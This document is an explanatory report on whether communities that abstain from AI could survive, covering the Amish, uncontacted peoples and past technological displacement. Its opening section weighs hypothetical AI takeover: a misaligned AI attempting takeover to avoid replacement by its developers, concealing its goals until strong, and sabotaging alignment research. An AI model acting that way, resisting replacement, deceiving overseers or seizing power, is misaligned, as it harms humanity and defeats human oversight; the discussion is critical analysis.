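Lawfare reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book and judged its central thesis unproven. The review identified three open questions: how hard it is to align AI, whether misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what would happen before the first superhuman system existed.

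The last of these may be the most hopeful, because a failed attempt would warn everyone. An AI system too weak to win might try anyway, perhaps because it expected its developers to replace it with a model that had different goals. *AI 2027* avoids this by having AI become vastly more capable within months and then wait patiently. If progress were slower, or if institutions set the pace of change, there would be more time for a clumsy attempt and for people to respond.

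A takeover attempt could also fail. Bales points out that people would fight back with whatever AI they still controlled, and might ally with some AI systems against others. Peaceful trade could then be safer for AI than force. He also notes that AI has a reason to control people only while it is strong enough to overpower them and weak enough to need their work or fear their resistance. A much stronger system might ignore people, but it could still take abstainers' land.

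Having several AI systems might not protect people either. One participant in the discussion of Soares's essay compared the systems to the colonial powers, which fought one another constantly and still conquered much of the world.

The number of steps is another reason for caution. If each of five steps has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the whole sequence has about a 33% chance. At 50% per step, that falls to about 3%. Fairly ordinary disagreements about each step can therefore produce a tenfold disagreement about the conclusion. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each step needs its own evidence, but also warn that blocking one path to catastrophe may leave others open.

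Critics also complain that the theory is hard to test. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists a critique by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu titled *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The concealment step leaves the theory open to that complaint, because believers can treat bad behaviour as confirmation and good behaviour as a disguise. Better methods for examining the inside of a model could make the theory easier to test. In *AI 2027* such methods produce a warning, but the company can dismiss it because they have produced so many false alarms.

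Bales's verdict seems about right. If AI turns out to be far more capable than people and has unlimited ambitions that ignore human welfare, the case that people would lose power is fairly strong. The arguments that AI will be like that remain speculative.

### The slow and sudden routes compared

The table compares the two routes from an abstainer's point of view, with seizure by people shown separately.

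| | Gradual disempowerment | Takeover by AI | Seizure by a few people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning time | Years or decades, but the signs are ambiguous | Perhaps none that people recognise | Some, if others can see who controls the most capable AI |
| Chance of reversing it | Good early on, then worse as dependence grows | Almost none after it succeeds | Poor while the rulers' AI stays loyal |
| Would aligning each AI system prevent it? | Perhaps not, because institutions could still drift | Yes, if it worked for every system powerful enough to take over | No, because obedient AI is what makes it possible |
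| Would living apart help? | Yes, for people with secure land and some income | Very little, except in a failed attempt | Only if the rulers do not want their land or obedience |

Owning a farm and having good neighbours can delay the effects of gradual disempowerment for a long time, but would do almost nothing to protect abstainers from a successful takeover. They would have to rely on AI developers and governments to prevent one. Training AI to obey its owner more reliably (third row) reduces the danger of a takeover by AI, but makes AI more useful to someone planning a coup. AI that refused unlawful orders from anyone would help prevent both.

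Davidson thinks the sudden dangers matter more. He can imagine every human losing power even if people solve alignment, but guesses that this is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long, because it would either be aligned enough to help researchers improve its successors or misaligned enough to sabotage their work. In the second case, the danger would be an ordinary takeover.

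His critics, including some who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, think he applies the wrong standard. One replied that AI systems are already not fully aligned, so assuming misalignment is not far-fetched. The same critic thought that leaders might knowingly accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years and their AI then does as it pleases, and that rivals would have to accept similar bargains to keep up. Another reader found the gradual case stronger because it does not require a detailed story. People with no economic value have usually done badly, and one can expect that to continue without knowing how.

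Davidson's tenfold difference gives abstainers little reason to worry less about gradual change. The outcome he considers less likely is one in which everyone loses power, including presidents and the owners of AI companies. If a farming family and most other people gradually lost power while a small elite kept it, he would count that as a concentration of power instead.

Gradual dependence on AI could also lead to a sudden takeover. In *AI 2027*, the AI needs no violence until the end because people have already given it factories and weapons, and their leaders trust it. Officials who use it every day feel that losing it would be like having to work without a laptop and being abandoned by their best friend. They would all find it hard to switch off, even with good evidence against it.

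Being economically necessary has also protected people. In the discussion of Davidson's essay, one participant observed that even terrible governments have mostly not killed or starved a large fraction of their citizens, and suggested that this was because the governments needed them. While AI still needed people to run mines and power stations, even a badly misaligned system would have a reason to keep them alive. Automation would gradually remove that reason. It would also reduce the number of soldiers and clerks who could refuse to take part in a coup. So abstainers have a stake in how far their country automates its army and ministries, even if they never deal with either.

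A sudden scare can slow the gradual process too. After the incidents of 2026, Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, and California sued OpenAI. A failed takeover would probably provoke a much stronger reaction. How far people could go in switching off the AI would depend on whether their hospitals, courts and power stations could still run without it.

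## What communities that live apart depend on

People who find these fears exaggerated often point to the Amish, who mostly live in rural North America, travel by horse and buggy, and do without television, mains electricity and cars of their own. The Amish prosper beside the richest economy in the world. If they can live without most of its technology, these skeptics argue, people who dislike AI can live without AI too.

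About 421,200 Amish lived in the United States and Canada in June 2026, according to the *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) from the Young Center, a research centre at Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania. The Young Center's *Amish Population Profile 2025* (2025) puts the population in 2000 at about 177,910, so it grew by 137% in 26 years. Families have five or more children on average, and at least 85% of those children join the church as young adults.

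If an Amish couple has five children and 85% of them stay in the church, an average of 4.25 people replace two parents. With families that large, the church would keep up its numbers even if only 40% stayed, ignoring people who die young or never marry. AI could therefore quadruple the share of young people who leave, from 15% to 60%, before the Amish began to decline.

Forecasts of Amish decline have been wrong before. In 1932 Lyle Fletcher, a geography student, doubted that the Amish of Holmes County, Ohio, could survive the arrival of cars and good roads. Their settlement had 13 congregations in 1920 and has nearly 270 today, according to *6 Things You Probably Didn't Know About Ohio's Largest Amish Community*, on the website Amish America. Fletcher had assumed they needed isolation, but hundreds of thousands of tourists now visit them every year.

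The same figures are much weaker evidence that anyone can opt out. The Young Center notes that few outsiders have joined and almost all the growth comes from Amish families. The Amish show that people raised in a close community can stay in it, but someone who wants to avoid AI and does not share their faith or speak their German dialect could not easily join. Successful communities are also easier to notice than failed ones. New Harmony, a cooperative village that the reformer Robert Owen founded in Indiana in 1825, failed within about two years.

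### How a church district decides about telephones

Each Amish district, usually 20 to 40 households, sets its own rules. The historian Steven Nolt explains in *You hold the whole world in your hand* (2015) that members review these rules, called the Ordnung, twice a year before communion. The rules are mostly unwritten and cover technology, among other things. Every baptised man and woman has an equal vote. The bishop cannot decide for them, but he can slow a change by keeping it off the agenda.

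Members of these communities care more about what a device would do to families and neighbours than about whether it saves time. They often let people use things they are not allowed to own. An Amish man may hire a driver, for example, but not buy a car, so he has to rely on someone else whenever he wants to travel far.

In the early 1900s, Amish households in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, installed telephones. Gossip on the lines caused quarrels, and in 1910 the households all disconnected their telephones. Telephones were still useful, so families put up shared booths at the ends of farm lanes, and businesspeople later moved theirs closer to their workshops. In the 1990s, building contractors began taking mobile phones to sites that had no landline, and many Amish saw these as just another business telephone.

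Then mobile phones gained internet access, which the Amish already forbade, so some districts in Illinois, Indiana and Pennsylvania replaced them with a box that connects an ordinary cordless handset to the wireless network. The box carries calls but no texts, video or data, and it is much harder to hide than a mobile phone.

Communities can more easily restrict a technology that is hard to hide, because members can enforce a shared rule only if they can see who is breaking it. Nolt describes the internet phone as a threat to the whole process, since it lets each person choose alone and out of sight. The process also works less well for technologies that spread quickly. Amish America's *Do Amish use telephones?* explains that once most members use a technology, church leaders find it harder to speak against it. Lock-in can therefore happen even inside a church that is trying to resist. AI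 may be harder to keep out than the internet was, because a person needs only a plain telephone to talk to an AI system that answers calls.

The New Atlantis' *Why We Need Amistics for AI* urges other communities to make choices about AI like those the Amish make about technology. ("Amistics" is the novelist Neal Stephenson's word for a culture's choices about which technologies to live with.) A village or a group of parents could easily discuss what to allow, but would find it harder to make people keep to the decision. An Amish member who defies the church, by contrast, risks losing the company of almost everyone he knows.

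### Fewer farms and more customers

Land is already expensive for the Amish. In 2004, a 100-acre farm in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, cost more than $1 million for the land alone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Outside World Touches Amish*. In Indiana, another of the main Amish states, farmland cost an average of $12,121 an acre in 2026, according to *Purdue Farmland Values and Cash Rent Survey Results*. At that price, a young couple would need about $970,000 for 80 acres, not including a house or livestock.

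Developers pay more for land than farmers do. Purdue University (2026) put the average price of Indiana land leaving farming at $27,260 an acre. Several respondents to the previous year's survey, covered in Purdue University's *Farmland Prices Increase Despite Downward Pressure*, said that data centres, solar farms and other large projects were driving up prices near them. But the statewide price of land leaving farming fell in both years, so AI does not yet seem to be pricing the Amish out of Indiana.

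Some Amish families move to find cheaper land. The Young Center counted 43 new settlements in the year to June 2026 and lists affordable farmland among the usual reasons for starting one. Between 2017 and 2026, the number of settlements rose from 3 to 14 in West Virginia and from 42 to 69 in Missouri, according to the Young Center's *Growth of Amish Settlements and Districts, 2017–2026* (2026). But if AI pushed up rents everywhere, as in Barnett's land model, families would have nowhere cheaper to go.

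Many Amish have stopped farming. In Holmes County, 71% of the men were farmers or farm labourers in 1965. By 2025, 11.4% of household heads with a listed occupation worked in farming, while about a third of the men worked in carpentry or construction. The share in farming is 41% in Lancaster County but 5.5% in the Geauga County settlement in Ohio. The Young Center's *Occupations* calls the move away from farming the biggest change in Amish society in the last century.

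The Amish dealt with a shortage of land by earning more money from outsiders. Hundreds of small Amish workshops make furniture, sheds and gazebos. Building crews travel long distances to work for non-Amish customers, and many men in northern Indiana assemble recreational vehicles in factories owned by outsiders. This has gone well. Religion Watch's *Amish work ethic driving upward mobility?* (2024) reports that between 2005 and 2019, average household income in Holmes County rose by 24% for 27-year-olds from poorer homes, the biggest relative increase of any American county. Only about 46% of the county's people are Amish, so Amish work can't account for all of that increase.

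An economy run by AI could take away this income in two ways. Robots might learn to build sheds and vehicles more cheaply, though Amish carpenters seem fairly safe from that for now. Customers might also stop buying because they have lost their own jobs, which are less safe. An accountant replaced by software will probably not order a gazebo, so an Amish workshop could lose its trade long before any robot could do its work.

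The Amish would keep the skills that reduce how much money they need, such as building one another's houses, growing some of their own food and caring for their elderly at home. Some customers would also still pay extra for handmade furniture. But families would still need cash for property tax, hospital bills and land for their children. When land became expensive, the Amish could turn to carpentry because other people were earning good wages. If wages fell while rents rose, they would lose that option when they most needed it.

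### Laws made for the Amish

The Amish also rely on legal exemptions. Wisconsin required all children to attend school until they were 16. A court fined two Amish fathers and one from a related church $5 each for refusing to send their 14- and 15-year-old children to school after the eighth grade. In 1972 the US Supreme Court ruled in the fathers' favor. Teaching American History's *Wisconsin v. Yoder* describes the ruling as exempting the young people of an entire religion from a general law.

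Chief Justice Warren Burger's reasoning would help few other abstainers. He wrote that a way of life based on purely secular beliefs would not have qualified, and gave the example of Henry David Thoreau, who went to live alone by a pond because he rejected the values of his time. A family that refused AI tutors because it thought people teach better would resemble Thoreau more than the Amish. It could still homeschool its children, which every American state allows, but a state legislature could require AI tutoring.

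Burger also gave weight to the Amish record of supporting themselves and refusing public welfare. If the Amish lost their customers to AI and some came to need public help, the precedent would still stand, but the facts it rested on would no longer be true, and the next court might be less sympathetic.

The exemption from Social Security, the federal pension and disability scheme, is narrower still. The Social Security Administration's *Services of Individuals Exempt From Social Security Taxes* (2004) explains that generally only members of Amish congregations or the related Mennonite churches qualify. Exempt employees must also give up their right to benefits. The law covers only religious groups that have existed since the end of 1950, which rules out any new community founded to avoid AI.

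This arrangement suits the Amish because they look after their own members. It could become a serious problem if AI replaced most work and the government supported people with payments instead. Families whose faith forbids them to accept public benefits would then need earnings more than anyone else, when they were hardest to find.

Everyday toleration depends more on local people than on the Supreme Court. In July 2026, officials in Bedford Township, Pennsylvania, planned to vote on new rules about steel wheels and manure on the roads, which would have made life difficult for Amish drivers. Residents filled the hallway, and everyone who spoke about the proposal defended the Amish. The officials did not hold the vote, according to Amish America's *Trade The Amish For Data Centers?*. The township's auditor pointed out that the Amish already pay several taxes that help maintain the roads, an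 argument that would be weaker if their businesses failed.

The same meeting discussed rules for data centres. Nobody had applied to build one, but officials said the state could take land for data centres by eminent domain. One resident asked whether the township would use Amish farms for that purpose if the Amish left. Amish America found no sign of such a plan. In a comment on the article, the sociologist Joe Donnermeyer, who studies the Amish, mentioned a settlement at LeRaysville, Pennsylvania, that had died out partly because of the noise and speed of lorries serving gas wells. An industry can therefore help end a settlement without buying its farms.

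### Children who could leave

Amish schools are even more cautious about technology than Amish homes. Most have little more than a clock, a stove and a hand pump for water. Children usually speak Pennsylvania Dutch, a German dialect, at home and learn English at school. They finish school at about 14 and then work with their parents or neighbours, so by the time they decide whether to join the church, they have a trade and know the people they would work with.

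AI would not affect most of what Amish communities depend on. Their schools need outside suppliers only for books and paper, the teachers are young Amish women, and the children practise the dialect with everyone around them. Scattered families who refuse AI have none of these advantages, which probably explains much of why their prospects differ from those of the Amish.

It is harder to say whether the children have a real choice. Justice William Douglas dissented in part from the 1972 ruling because the Court had mostly considered what the parents wanted. Only one of the three children had testified about her wishes, and he thought the others should have had the same chance. A young person who leaves has eight years of schooling and few friends outside. Churches generally shun people who leave after baptism but not those who leave before it, so someone who leaves at 18 loses much less than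 someone who leaves at 30.

AI could make leaving the community harder or easier. A young man who leaves today can find work on a building site without a diploma. If AI and robots did that work, leaving could mean poverty, and more young people might stay because they had no alternative. The population figures would look good, but fewer of those who stayed would have chosen to. If the outside world instead paid everyone a comfortable income, anyone could leave without needing a job, and the church would find out how many members preferred its way of life.

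Pressure of this kind might also change which Amish groups survive. In Holmes County, women in the New Order, one of the less strict groups, have an average of 5.8 children, while women in the very strict Swartzentruber group have 10.4. If both groups lost the same share of their young people, the stricter group would make up more of the population with each generation.

### Peoples who avoid contact

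Some peoples live without any outside customers. Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025) estimates that at least 196 Indigenous groups in ten countries avoid outsiders, 124 of them in Brazil. They know that other people exist, and many have metal tools that they found, took or traded for. They depend on forest and on outsiders staying out of it, not on wages or exemptions from school.

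Survival International campaigns for these peoples, and its count is higher than others. It estimated 70 groups in 2000 and attributes much of the increase since then to better evidence. It says that logging threatens nearly 65% of the groups, mining more than 40% and farming companies more than 20%. It expects more than 90 groups to disappear within ten years if nothing changes. That forecast is less certain than the list of threats, because nobody can observe these groups closely.

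Contact with outsiders has killed many people in these communities, mainly through diseases to which they had no immunity. *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia* (Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill, 2015) compiles records of 117 epidemics in 59 societies between 1875 and 2008. On average, an epidemic killed 25% of the population within a year. Some killed less than 1%, and one killed 97%.

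Survival International gives a much higher figure, saying that disease typically kills more than 80% of newly contacted peoples in the Brazilian Amazon. Both figures can be right, because one epidemic often followed another. If six epidemics each killed a quarter of a people and no children were born in between, 82% would die. The Nambikwara lost 90% of their population between 1948 and 1956, according to *The Articulation of the Indigenous Peoples of Brazil*.

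Contact has become less deadly. Walker and colleagues estimated from the trend in their data that an epidemic would kill 24% of a people contacted in 1963 but 10% of one contacted in 2015. Good care can reduce the death rate further. When outsiders contacted a band of 25 Ache in Paraguay in 1978, missionaries and anthropologists gave them antibiotics and food, and only one person died of contact-related disease. But the care has to last for years. Missionaries looked after the Yora of Peru for up to six months, and when the missionaries went on leave, dozens of Yora died within a few weeks.

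Most countries that protect these groups do so by closing land to outsiders. Brazilian officials look for footprints, abandoned shelters and gardens to confirm that a group exists. They can then temporarily restrict entry while they survey the land and mark its boundary. Finally, the president confirms the territory by decree. Officials confirmed the presence of the Kawahiva, in Mato Grosso, in 1999 but finished marking their 411,000 hectares only in July 2026, according to Mongabay's *Brazil marks borders for isolated Indigenous group in the Amazon after decades* (2026). They cut a path around the forest and put up about 140 signs. Loggers and land-grabbers had moved in during the delay. Another 36 groups in Brazil live on land with no protected status.

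A legal boundary also gives little protection without guards. In November 2026, about 20 isolated Awá people approached a government post in Arariboia, a protected territory in north-eastern Brazil where illegal logging continues. They apparently asked for yams and took them back into the forest, as ABC News' *Rare encounter with isolated Indigenous people in Brazil raises concerns over safety* (2026) reports. Nobody knows why they came. If loggers had driven away the animals the Awá hunt, they may have come because they could no longer feed themselves. In that case, their isolation was no longer a real choice.

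The Sentinelese have been more fortunate. They live alone on North Sentinel, an Indian island about the size of Manhattan, and have fired arrows at visitors for more than a century. In 2018 they killed an American missionary who had come to convert them. India occasionally tried to contact them until the late 1990s, and now forbids people to approach the island.

Their weapons keep out missionaries and fishermen, but could not stop a government that badly wanted the island. The Shompen, most of whom also reject contact, live in the same Indian territory on Great Nicobar, where the government plans to build a huge port near one of the world's busiest shipping routes. On the Indonesian island of Halmahera, about 500 uncontacted Hongana Manyawa live above nickel deposits. Survival International says the mining companies have known about them for at least a dozen years. All three peoples made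 much the same choice, but it has been much safer for the one whose land nobody needs.

### Whether a richer society would be more tolerant

The Amish and the Sentinelese live beside societies run by people, and they depend on those people. Customers buy Amish furniture, and neighbours turn up at a township meeting. In Arariboia, Guajajara volunteers patrol the forest they share with the Awá, and intruders have killed some of the volunteers for it. The survival of these communities is good evidence that people can refuse a technology most others want, but much weaker evidence that they could do so in a society where AI has replaced the customers or the neighbours have lost their influence.

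A community that lives apart can rely on public money instead of customers for a while. Many Haredi Jews in Israel, who follow a strict form of Judaism, use "kosher" phones that block the internet. Many of the men study religious texts full time, and their families live partly on public stipends and the wives' wages. The stipends have depended heavily on Haredi parties, whose votes governments have often needed to stay in power.

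The arrangement has also caused resentment, especially because most Haredi men have not served in the army. In June 2024 Israel's Supreme Court ruled that the government had no legal basis for exempting religious students and could not keep funding seminaries for students who should be serving. AI might ease this conflict if armies needed fewer soldiers and hardly anyone else worked either. But a few thousand families who refused AI would have too few votes to make a government pay for their way of life.

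The best reason for optimism is that AI could make society so rich that tolerating such groups would cost almost nothing. History gives this some support. The United States drove many Indigenous peoples off their land when it was much poorer, and today it grants the Amish exemptions. Doctors can now prevent most of the deaths that contact used to cause. AI could also help with enforcement, since monitoring a forest boundary with satellites and drones could work far better than posting 140 signs.

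A wealthy society can afford to protect communities that live apart, but somebody still has to want to protect them. The missionaries who left the Yora had not run out of money. Growing wealth also increases demand for timber, nickel and ports, the demand that threatens most uncontacted peoples today. Companies that wanted these peoples' land would still have reason to lobby for it, however little it cost the country to leave them alone. Private owners can provide some protection. Near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, a farmer turned down $15.7 million from data-centre developers for 261 acres and instead sold the development rights to a farmland trust for just under $2 million. Fortune (2026) reported that the sale guarantees the land will be used only for farming.

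Tolerating the Amish may also require the rest of the country to give up more as their numbers grow. If they formed about 70,000 households and each had 80 acres, they would need 5.6 million acres, or 0.6% of American farmland. But their population doubles about every 20 years. After a century at that rate there would be about 13.5 million Amish, and 80-acre farms for every household would take up 20% of the country's farmland. Most Amish no longer farm, though, and such rapid growth may not last. Smaller families would ease the pressure on land, but they would also make it harder for the Amish to keep up their numbers when some of their children leave.

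## How societies have adapted to fast technological change

Most people have adopted new technology, or lost work to it, and carried on, without trying to live apart from it as the Amish do. This is a common reason for expecting people to cope with AI, because every wave of machines has brought predictions of ruin, yet most rich countries are far richer than they were before those machines arrived.

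A society can adapt to a new technology while the people whose work disappeared do not. Those who recover may have to give up their old way of life, as when a weaver leaves the loom to carry bricks. It therefore helps to ask separately whether the society adapted, whether the people affected did, and whether anyone could carry on in the old way. Abstainers care most about the last of these, which economists rarely measure.

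### Weavers and the power loom

In the 1780s, new spinning mills flooded Britain with cheap cotton yarn. This suddenly increased demand for the weavers who turned it into cloth, mostly at home on handlooms. Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, estimates that between 1793 and 1817 they earned 93% more than they would have if their pay had kept its old ratio to a building labourer's.

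Handloom weavers' high pay helped to ruin them, because it made even a poor machine worth using. William Horrocks's power loom of 1802 averaged 35 passes of the shuttle a minute, while a good weaver managed 65 by hand. Mills could still profit by running it for 12 to 14 hours a day and hiring women, who earned less than handloom weavers. In Allen's model, without the weavers' boom a piece of standard cloth would have cost 245 pence instead of 300, and power looms would have had to run about twice as fast to compete. Engineers did not reach that speed until around 1820.

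| Year | Cotton cloth woven by power | Power looms | Handloom weavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 0% | hundreds | 184,000 |
| 1820 | 10% | 14,000 | 240,000 |
| 1832 | 55% | 100,000 | 227,000 |
| 1835 | 71% | 109,000 | 188,000 |
| 1845 | 95% | 225,000 | 60,000 |
| 1860 | 100% | 400,000 | 10,000 |

These are Allen's estimates for Britain, to the nearest thousand. Pay fell well before the number of hand weavers did. Earnings collapsed in the 1820s, yet in 1832, when machines wove more than half of all cotton cloth, there were only 5% fewer hand weavers than in 1820. Many people seem to have kept weaving for less and less money because it was the trade they knew. Between 1835 and 1845, about two-thirds of the weavers left the trade, far more than would normally have retired in ten years. By the middle of the century, building labourers earned three to four times as much as the remaining weavers.

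The weavers tried to stop this. They asked Parliament for a legal minimum wage in 1808, without success, and in 1826 crowds in Lancashire smashed more than a thousand power looms. Mill owners replaced the looms, and Britain had about seven times as many in 1832 as in 1820.

Britain as a whole adapted, though slowly. Cloth became much cheaper, and real wages began to rise around the 1840s. Allen thinks the immediate cause of the rise was probably the growth of new, more productive jobs. He relies on a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in which automation makes labour cheaper, which gives firms more reason to create new work for people. The rise in wages came late for a weaver who had started at 20 in 1815 and was 45 by 1840. Allen's figures describe the trade, not individual weavers, so they cannot show how many found better work or how their children did.

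Hand weaving lasted longer where people were poor. In the 1840s Ulster's linen weavers still worked by hand, although the cotton power loom could have woven linen with minor changes. According to Allen, Irish labour was too cheap to be worth replacing. Famine and emigration then reduced the workforce, wages rose in the 1850s, and power looms spread. An old trade can therefore survive because its workers earn very little, but people who want to avoid a new technology don't want to live that way. In England anyone could still weave at home, but hardly anyone could make a living from it, and the handloom eventually became what Allen calls a plaything of the "artsy-craftsy middle class".

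### Telephone operators

In 1920, operators connected most American telephone calls by plugging wires into a board, and this was one of the most common jobs for young women. AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephone network, then began installing switches that let callers dial calls themselves. By 1940, these switches served over half of the network.

In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) used the fact that similar cities switched to dial telephones at different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got them in December 1924, and Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, got them in March 1939. The study compared 261 cities of up to 100,000 people that had switched by 1940 with nearly 2,600 that had not.

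When AT&T automated a city's telephone exchanges, the number of young operators there fell by 50% to 80%. This removed nearly 2% of all jobs among young, white, American-born women, the group AT&T mostly hired. Yet women who grew up after the change were about as likely to have a job as those before them. Among those in work, the share who were operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share who were typists or secretaries rose by 0.5 points and the share in restaurants by 0.8. Women under 21 moved mainly into restaurant work and ended up in slightly worse-paid occupations. The estimate for total employment is not very precise, so a small fall is possible, but a fall as large as the loss of operator jobs is unlikely.

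The operators who already had the job did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees to follow them through census records, because many women had changed their names when they married. Ten years later, operators who had been over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working if their city had switched. Among operators of all ages, those still working were in occupations that paid roughly 5% less than they would otherwise have had. The US Women's Bureau surveyed 78 displaced operators at the time. After a year, 18 were back with the telephone company and 33 had other jobs, but many had been unemployed in between and earned less than before.

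Most of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross take this as a sign that employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Depression, when fewer employers were hiring.

In cities of this size, the telephone company usually switched every subscriber to dialing at the same time, so even callers who liked to ask an operator for the doctor had to dial local calls themselves. Probably few people suffered much from this, but it shows how completely one company's decision can remove a human service, even when the staff and many of the customers would have preferred to keep it.

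### Towns that recovered without their workers

A place can look as though it has recovered because new people have taken jobs there. Much of what economists know about this comes from the "China shock", the surge in Chinese exports after 2000. The shock came from trade rather than technology, but a chair maker can lose work to a cheaper factory abroad much as they can to a cheaper machine.

*How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025) describes the pressure on whole industries, such as textiles and furniture, after the United States normalised trade with China in 2000 and China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Towns that specialised in these goods faced far more competition than other towns, so researchers can compare the two groups. *Places versus People* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison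 using records that linked employers to their workers between 2000 and 2019.

After 2010, employment in the exposed places more than recovered, even as manufacturing kept shrinking. Most of the new workers were either young adults who had been below working age when the shock came or immigrants taking their first American jobs. Very few were former factory workers who had changed industry. The former factory workers did not fully regain their lost earnings, but most kept working, and they stayed in the same towns while the jobs and people around them changed. Autor and colleagues found that few people moved between these places and the rest of the country until at least 2019, although economists usually expect people to leave places with fewer opportunities.

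The share of adults in work also stayed low. Suppose a town has 10,000 adults and 6,000 of them work. Imports destroy 500 jobs, and later 1,500 immigrants and school-leavers join the adult population and 900 of them find work. The town now has 6,400 workers, 400 more than before, so someone who looked only at the number of jobs would miss the 500 people who lost theirs. But the share of adults who work has fallen from 60% to 56%.

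*Places versus People* cites studies that found the same pattern outside the United States. In Finland, Germany and the United Kingdom, workers exposed to Chinese imports had slower earnings growth than comparable workers in other industries. People who abstain from AI would be in much the same position as these workers, because they intend to stay where they are and keep doing what they do. Good figures for the whole area would be little evidence of how they were doing.

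### Snowmobiles among the Skolt Sámi

Reindeer herders in northern Finland had more say than weavers or operators, because they bought the new machines themselves. The anthropologist Pertti Pelto knew the Skolt Sámi community at Sevettijärvi from the late 1950s, when people herded on skis and with reindeer sleds. His book *The Snowmobile Revolution* (1973) describes what followed. The first snowmobiles arrived in the early 1960s, and within about ten years almost every household had one. A trip to the shops in Norway and back took three days by sled and five hours by snowmobile.

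At first, nothing seemed to compel herders to use snowmobiles. A sled reindeer ate lichen and could be replaced from the herd, but a snowmobile cost about $1,000 to buy and about $425 a year in fuel and repairs. The yearly cost was much harder on small herders, at about $35 an animal for a herd of 12 compared with about $8 for a herd of 52. Herders without a snowmobile could not keep up once others used them for roundups.

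Snowmobiles frightened the reindeer, which became wilder and had fewer calves. The average household had owned about 52 reindeer before snowmobiles and had about 12 by 1971. About two-thirds of households had stopped herding, while one family that had bought a snowmobile early owned about a third of the community's reindeer. Each purchase had made sense to the buyer, but most families probably would not have voted for the result.

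The Skolt community survived, partly with public money, and people who no longer herded could still be Skolt. *Unstitched ethnic revivalism* (2010), a blog post, quotes Pelto's later observation that a revival of Skolt identity from the late 1970s was linked to Finnish unemployment policy. Housewives became eligible for unemployment benefits, and craft courses counted as job training, even for people who had not thought of themselves as unemployed. This gave some people new reasons to learn the old crafts.

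Pelto's account is limited evidence about technology in general. He studied a few hundred people who had lost their homeland to the Soviet Union after the Second World War and had been rebuilding their lives elsewhere. Roads, schools and paid jobs were changing the area in the same years, and he had no similar community without snowmobiles to compare it with. The snowmobile's effects also differed between regions. *The Steel Dog in the Canadian Arctic* describes a similarly rapid change in Canada, where snowmobiles largely replaced dog teams in the late 1960s. But Stammler argues in *Mobile Phone Revolution in the Tundra* that the snowmobile was much less revolutionary for the nomads of the Russian tundra.

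### Steel axes among the Yir Yoront

Even a simple tool can disrupt social arrangements that seem largely unrelated to it. The anthropologist Lauriston Sharp lived among the Yir Yoront and neighbouring Aboriginal groups on Australia's Cape York Peninsula in the 1930s. His paper *Steel Axes for Stone-Age Australians* (1952) describes how the steel axe affected them.

Yir Yoront men made and owned stone axes, but women used them most, largely to cut firewood. A woman had to ask her husband or another male relative each time she needed one, which regularly reminded both of them of his authority. The stone came from quarries about 400 miles south. Men got it from trading partners in exchange for spears tipped with stingray barbs, often at large dry-season gatherings.

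Missionaries then handed out steel axes to men, women and young people alike. Some older men had to borrow axes from their wives or sons. Men also needed their trading partners less, so they had less reason to go to the gatherings. A myth explained where the stone axe came from and which clan it belonged to, but the steel axe had no such myth. Steel axes did save work, but Sharp noticed that people spent most of the extra time sleeping.

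Sharp thought the steel axe was "hacking at the supports of the entire cultural system" and predicted that people would abandon their totemic beliefs, the myths that tied each clan to particular animals, objects and places. Taylor later checked this prediction, which is unusual for this kind of study. In *Goods and Gods*, Taylor describes living from 1968 at the Edward River settlement, mostly among the Yir Yoront's neighbours, whom Sharp had also studied.

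The beliefs had survived. Children and adults could name their totems without hesitation, and men still owned the axes and lent them to women. People had also adapted their myths to include newcomers. In one, a hut full of people catches fire, and those who jump out first, unburnt, become the white people. When the government built permanent houses, families could no longer abandon a house after a death as custom required, so they developed a ceremony to make the house fit to live in again. Some practices had ended, including the big initiation ceremonies, last held at the settlement in 1946.

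At the Edward River settlement, Taylor (1984) reports in *Of acts and axes*, there was widespread alcohol abuse, fights quite often ended in a killing, and children and old people were neglected. The Edward River people had invited the missionaries in 1938 and at first largely fed themselves by hunting, fishing and gardening. Taylor writes that rations, wages and work schedules later made them almost totally dependent on the mission's staff. In 1966 the men earned, on average, less than a quarter of Queensland's basic wage.

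Axes alone did not cause all this. Cattlemen passing through the region in the 1860s had killed at least 30 people in a single clash, and cattle stations, missions and government control followed. Sharp could not separate the effect of the axes from that of the people who brought them. His most convincing evidence is the quarrels over who had to borrow from whom, because they clearly involved the axe. He wrongly forecast collapse partly because he thought the beliefs were too rigid to absorb anything new. People who predict that AI will destroy a culture could make the same mistake, but Taylor's work also shows that people can keep their culture's stories while losing control of their daily lives.

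### Young workers in 2026

The evidence on AI and jobs is mixed, but any effect seems to fall mainly on people trying to start work. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, Stanford, August 2026) reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In France, the Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, though total headcount had not clearly fallen.

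Canadian data suggest that youth hiring fell for reasons other than AI. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). A weak job market hurts new entrants first, with or without AI, because firms can stop hiring more easily than they can dismiss people.

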